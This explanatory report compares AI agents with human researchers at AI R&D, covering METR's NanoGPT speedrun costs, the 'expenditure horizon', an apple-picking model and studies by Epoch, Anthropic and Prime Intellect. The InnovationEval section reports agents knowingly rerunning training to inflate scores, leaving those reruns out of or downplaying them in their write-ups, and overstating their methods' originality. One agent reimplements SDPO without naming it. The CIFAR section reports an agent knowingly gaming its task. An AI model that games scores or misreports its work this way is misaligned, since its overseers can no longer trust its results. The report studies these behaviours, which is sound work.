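To estimate what such gains cost, METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records between them. They estimated that six of those records took 142 hours and gave a total speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind each record from its code and discussion. These estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%, but they were too low for the six records the contributors had estimated, so METR multiplied them by 1.58 to get about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, a 1% speedup costs about $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

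This estimate may be much too low. One of the two contributors also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that contributor's 18 records, this adds about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records in the interviews took on average. METR also left out work by the researchers whose papers some contributors drew on.

The difference in how METR treats GPU costs matters less. METR counts them for the agents, where they made up about 70% to 90% of spending on most runs, but ignores them for people. The two contributors had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one told METR that the bottleneck was ideas. Including that spending would raise the human cost only slightly.

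### The expenditure horizon

METR condenses each run into one number, the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. If A(x) is the agent's percentage speedup after spending x dollars, and people need c dollars for each 1%, the horizon h is the point where

A(h) = h / c

With less money than this, the agent gets further than a person would. With more, the person does.

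Suppose a person needs $2,500 for each 1% improvement, while an agent gains 1% from its first $1,000, another 0.3% from its second $1,000, and nothing after that. A person would need 1.3 × $2,500 = $3,250 to match the agent, so the horizon is $3,250. But a sensible buyer would switch to a person after the first $1,000, because a person would make the next 0.3% improvement for $750 instead of $1,000. The agent saves this buyer $2,500 − $1,000 = $1,500. METR calls this amount the cost saving, and it can be much smaller than the horizon.

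GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, and the other four models' horizons ranged from $600 to $3,300. The result depends heavily on the assumed human cost.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the assumed cost of human work tenfold makes Opus 4.8's horizon 120 times as long. People overtake the agent while it is still making its first small gains if human work is cheap, but only after its progress has nearly stopped if human work is expensive. The $14,400 figure is an extrapolation, since it exceeds the $10,000 limit on each run.

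The measured speedups don't depend on this assumption, so they are safer to quote than the horizons. At METR's central estimate, $10,000 would buy a 4% speedup from people, compared with 1.5% from Opus 4.8. METR puts the total human work on the speedrun at about $250,000, and concludes that autonomous agents have so far had little effect on the speedrun's progress.

METR thinks its agents ran many wasteful experiments because they always had 32 processors available. The agents could make the same gains for less money, but METR doubts that a cheaper setup would increase the largest speedup they can reach.

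### The apple-picking model

Ten agents may not beat ten people, even if one agent can beat one person with the first $1,000. METR explains this with an apple-picking model, in which possible improvements are like apples on a tree. Agents quickly pick the low apples and then stall because they can't reach the rest, while people pick more slowly but can reach higher.

Suppose a tree has 1,000 apples and agents can reach 200 of them. If people pick half the apples at random, 500 remain and agents can reach about 100 of those, still 20%. If agents instead pick 150 of the apples they can reach, 850 remain and they can reach only 50 of those, or about 6%.

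The model therefore makes three predictions.

- Agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.
- Earlier human work on a problem doesn't change how agents compare with people.
- Earlier work by agents makes later agents look worse.

It also implies that each new generation of models will bring a burst of progress on old problems, after which further progress will again depend on people. For now, the best plan would be to spend money on agents first, then on people once the agents slow down. This will no longer hold if agents become able to find every improvement themselves.

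METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, is the best-known support for the first prediction. It compared human experts and AI agents on the same machine-learning engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents ran on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which are more than two years old, so the time budget at which experts overtake agents would be different today.

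The speedrun data only partly fit the model. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 stalled almost immediately, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving as spending reached thousands of dollars. Each doubling of the budget added a roughly similar gain, so their progress per dollar slowed without stopping.

Testing the second prediction would require starting agents from records of different ages. METR did start some agents from record 12, set in November 2024, but their output reflected later records. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", then added one that a contributor had introduced two records later. METR discarded these runs as evidence. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none of their answers showed knowledge of them.

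The third prediction suggests that METR's results may understate what the agents can do, because record 78 already included an optimization written by AI.

### Rediscovering a human method

The speedrun rewards many small improvements. InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, tests whether an agent can invent one substantial new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results, from October. The agents had to invent a technique that improved on a strong existing baseline. Epoch compared their gains with those of the target, SDPO, a recent training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

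GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the rules allowed, the figure dropped to 15%. Even that part seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

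Both agents nevertheless reported better results than their methods deserved. They reran nearly identical training until they got a good score, and their written reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out entirely. Both write-ups also presented the methods as more original than they were. People had to check each result by hand, which used up some of the time an automated researcher is supposed to save.

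Two newer models did better, but they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It never named the method in its write-up, though it had searched the starting code for the term "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, then gave up after several failed experiments. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether the newer models are better at inventing methods. Neither model matched the original result, so knowing about a method wasn't enough to reproduce its performance.

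The 15% comes from one target, SDPO, which is unusually demanding because Epoch chose a method that had already worked well enough to publish. Most human attempts at a new training method don't get that far, and a typical researcher starting from the same baseline with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might also have achieved little. The result is therefore good evidence that these agents can't reliably match successful human research, but it doesn't show that they do worse than an average researcher. Testing that would require several research teams to attempt the same task without knowing about SDPO.

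### Agents against 28 researchers

In Anthropic's August study, Claude Opus 4.8 agents did outperform human researchers at finding ways to train bad behaviour out of small models. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the problems. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the study's ten problems. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up a proposal, but the idea had to be their own. The study's team then implemented each idea and trained the model with three random seeds.

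The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human researchers closed 20%. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents worked on each problem, at about $4 an hour each in model fees, so overtaking the best human idea cost roughly $130 plus GPU time. The researchers earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 per idea.

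The conditions strongly favoured the agents. They could test a method, read its scores and try again for up to 48 hours, while the researchers had to submit a proposal without running it. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 methods for each problem, compared with an average of about four human ideas. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

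The lack of testing did more harm because a method got zero if it failed to improve even one benchmark or clearly damaged the model's general abilities. On three of the seven problems, no human idea got a valid score above zero. A researcher who could see the scores might have fixed such a failure by changing a learning rate or adding some training data.

The researchers knew the problems from their own work, but the agents could learn how the particular models and benchmarks responded. Eight hours is plenty of time to write a proposal, but not to work through the failed experiments that normally follow. Contributors to the speedrun told METR in interviews that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. Anthropic therefore compared how well people can design a method on paper with how well agents can develop one by experiment.

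A second experiment further supports the agents' result. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that each began with one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and both groups did about equally well. If the human ideas had been much better starting points that only needed some testing, the first group should have done better. However, the agents were free to drop the human idea, and they tended to end up with similar methods whatever they started from. On jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made their methods more varied only for about the first 20 attempts.

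In the weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues, the human researchers could run experiments and still finished far behind the agents. But only two people took part, and they tuned published methods while the agents developed new ones. A fairer version of either study would give several researchers 48 hours and the same GPUs and scoring system as the agents, then score each side's chosen method on new data. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies might also have done better, because they have stronger incentives and more resources.

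### AI-written records and newer models

By April 2026, four recent records on the main speedrun were credited to AI systems. One replaced Python loops with faster library calls and saved about 1.2%. Another combined two GPU operations and saved about 0.9%. These gains are close to the recent human average. They are much smaller than the 21% that people got from the Muon optimizer in October 2024, but nobody was making gains that large by 2026. The main difference is that Muon was a deeper change. Developers of much larger models went on to adopt it, whereas the two AI changes are standard techniques that a programmer might apply to any slow program.

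Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 agents set the May record on the optimizer track after about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 GPU-hours over two weeks. The winning program took 60 fewer steps than the human record, a 2% improvement. The agents had access to the human records and earlier submissions.

In August, Prime Intellect repeated the test without internet access, partly because it suspected that agents had paid too much attention to existing submissions. This time the agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, 690 more than the human record of 2,600. The table gives results for five of the 18 models in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

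| Model | Best after 24 hours | Best overall | Share of the gap closed | Agent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 (better of two setups) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |

No model matched the human record. Opus 4.8 didn't reach the 2,930 steps its predecessor reached in May with internet access, which suggests that access to human work gave the May agents a large head start. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

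Fable 5's result fits the apple-picking model less well than the older models' results. It saved 280 steps in the first day and another 284 by the end of its run, so its progress had slowed but not stopped. Its lead over Opus 5 is harder to interpret, because it was only 35 steps after 24 hours, and the final lead of 194 came with three times as much agent time. These are also the best of several runs per model, since the 18 models shared 153 runs.

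*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest from mid-2026 to train an image classifier as fast as possible. With 100 million tokens each, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record of 1.98 seconds. Fable found a way to train on smaller images and reached 1.828 seconds, a gain of 7.6%. It also gamed the task, sometimes knowingly, so people had to regrade its work to isolate the real speedup. The 1.98-second record may not have been purely human work, since it appears to have come from Hiverge, a company whose AI system has also set a record on the NanoGPT speedrun.

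None of these tests includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models of December 2026. The change from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 within a few months suggests that METR's July figures are too low for current models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

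### Do strong baselines understate what agents add?

Dozens of people had spent two years speeding up the NanoGPT training script before METR's agents started on it. Very little research code gets that much attention, so one can object that a 1.5% gain there is a poor guide to how much the same agents would improve an ordinary laboratory's code.

The results for Opus 4.8 support this objection. It gained nothing on the image-classification record and 1.5% on the main NanoGPT record. On the optimizer track, where it started from a baseline well short of the human record, it cut the number of steps by 8.3%. The three tasks differ in other ways too, but the gain was largest where the starting point left the most room for improvement. Still, a 142-fold speedup is useful to someone whose program really is written in plain Python, even if any expert could have provided it, because many laboratories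 don't have an expert with time to do the work.

The objection is weaker when the claim is about how fast AI can improve AI. An agent can bring neglected code up to the standard of the best human code only once. After that, progress depends on how much the agent can improve code that is already good, which is what METR measured. It is hard to know whether neglected or well-optimized code is more common inside AI companies. Experts have probably spent years improving the main training code, but the companies also write a lot of new code that nobody has had time to optimize.

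Measuring agents on their own may also understate what they add, because most researchers use AI as an assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had an AI assistant, the study doesn't show how much faster either model makes people than working alone.

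AI tools don't always help people. In an earlier METR experiment, from 2025, experienced programmers worked more slowly with these tools than without them.

Reporting gains over both the code now in use and the best human version would settle much of this dispute. For AlgoTune's network problem, the gain over the code now in use is 142x, but the gain over the best human version may be close to 1x.
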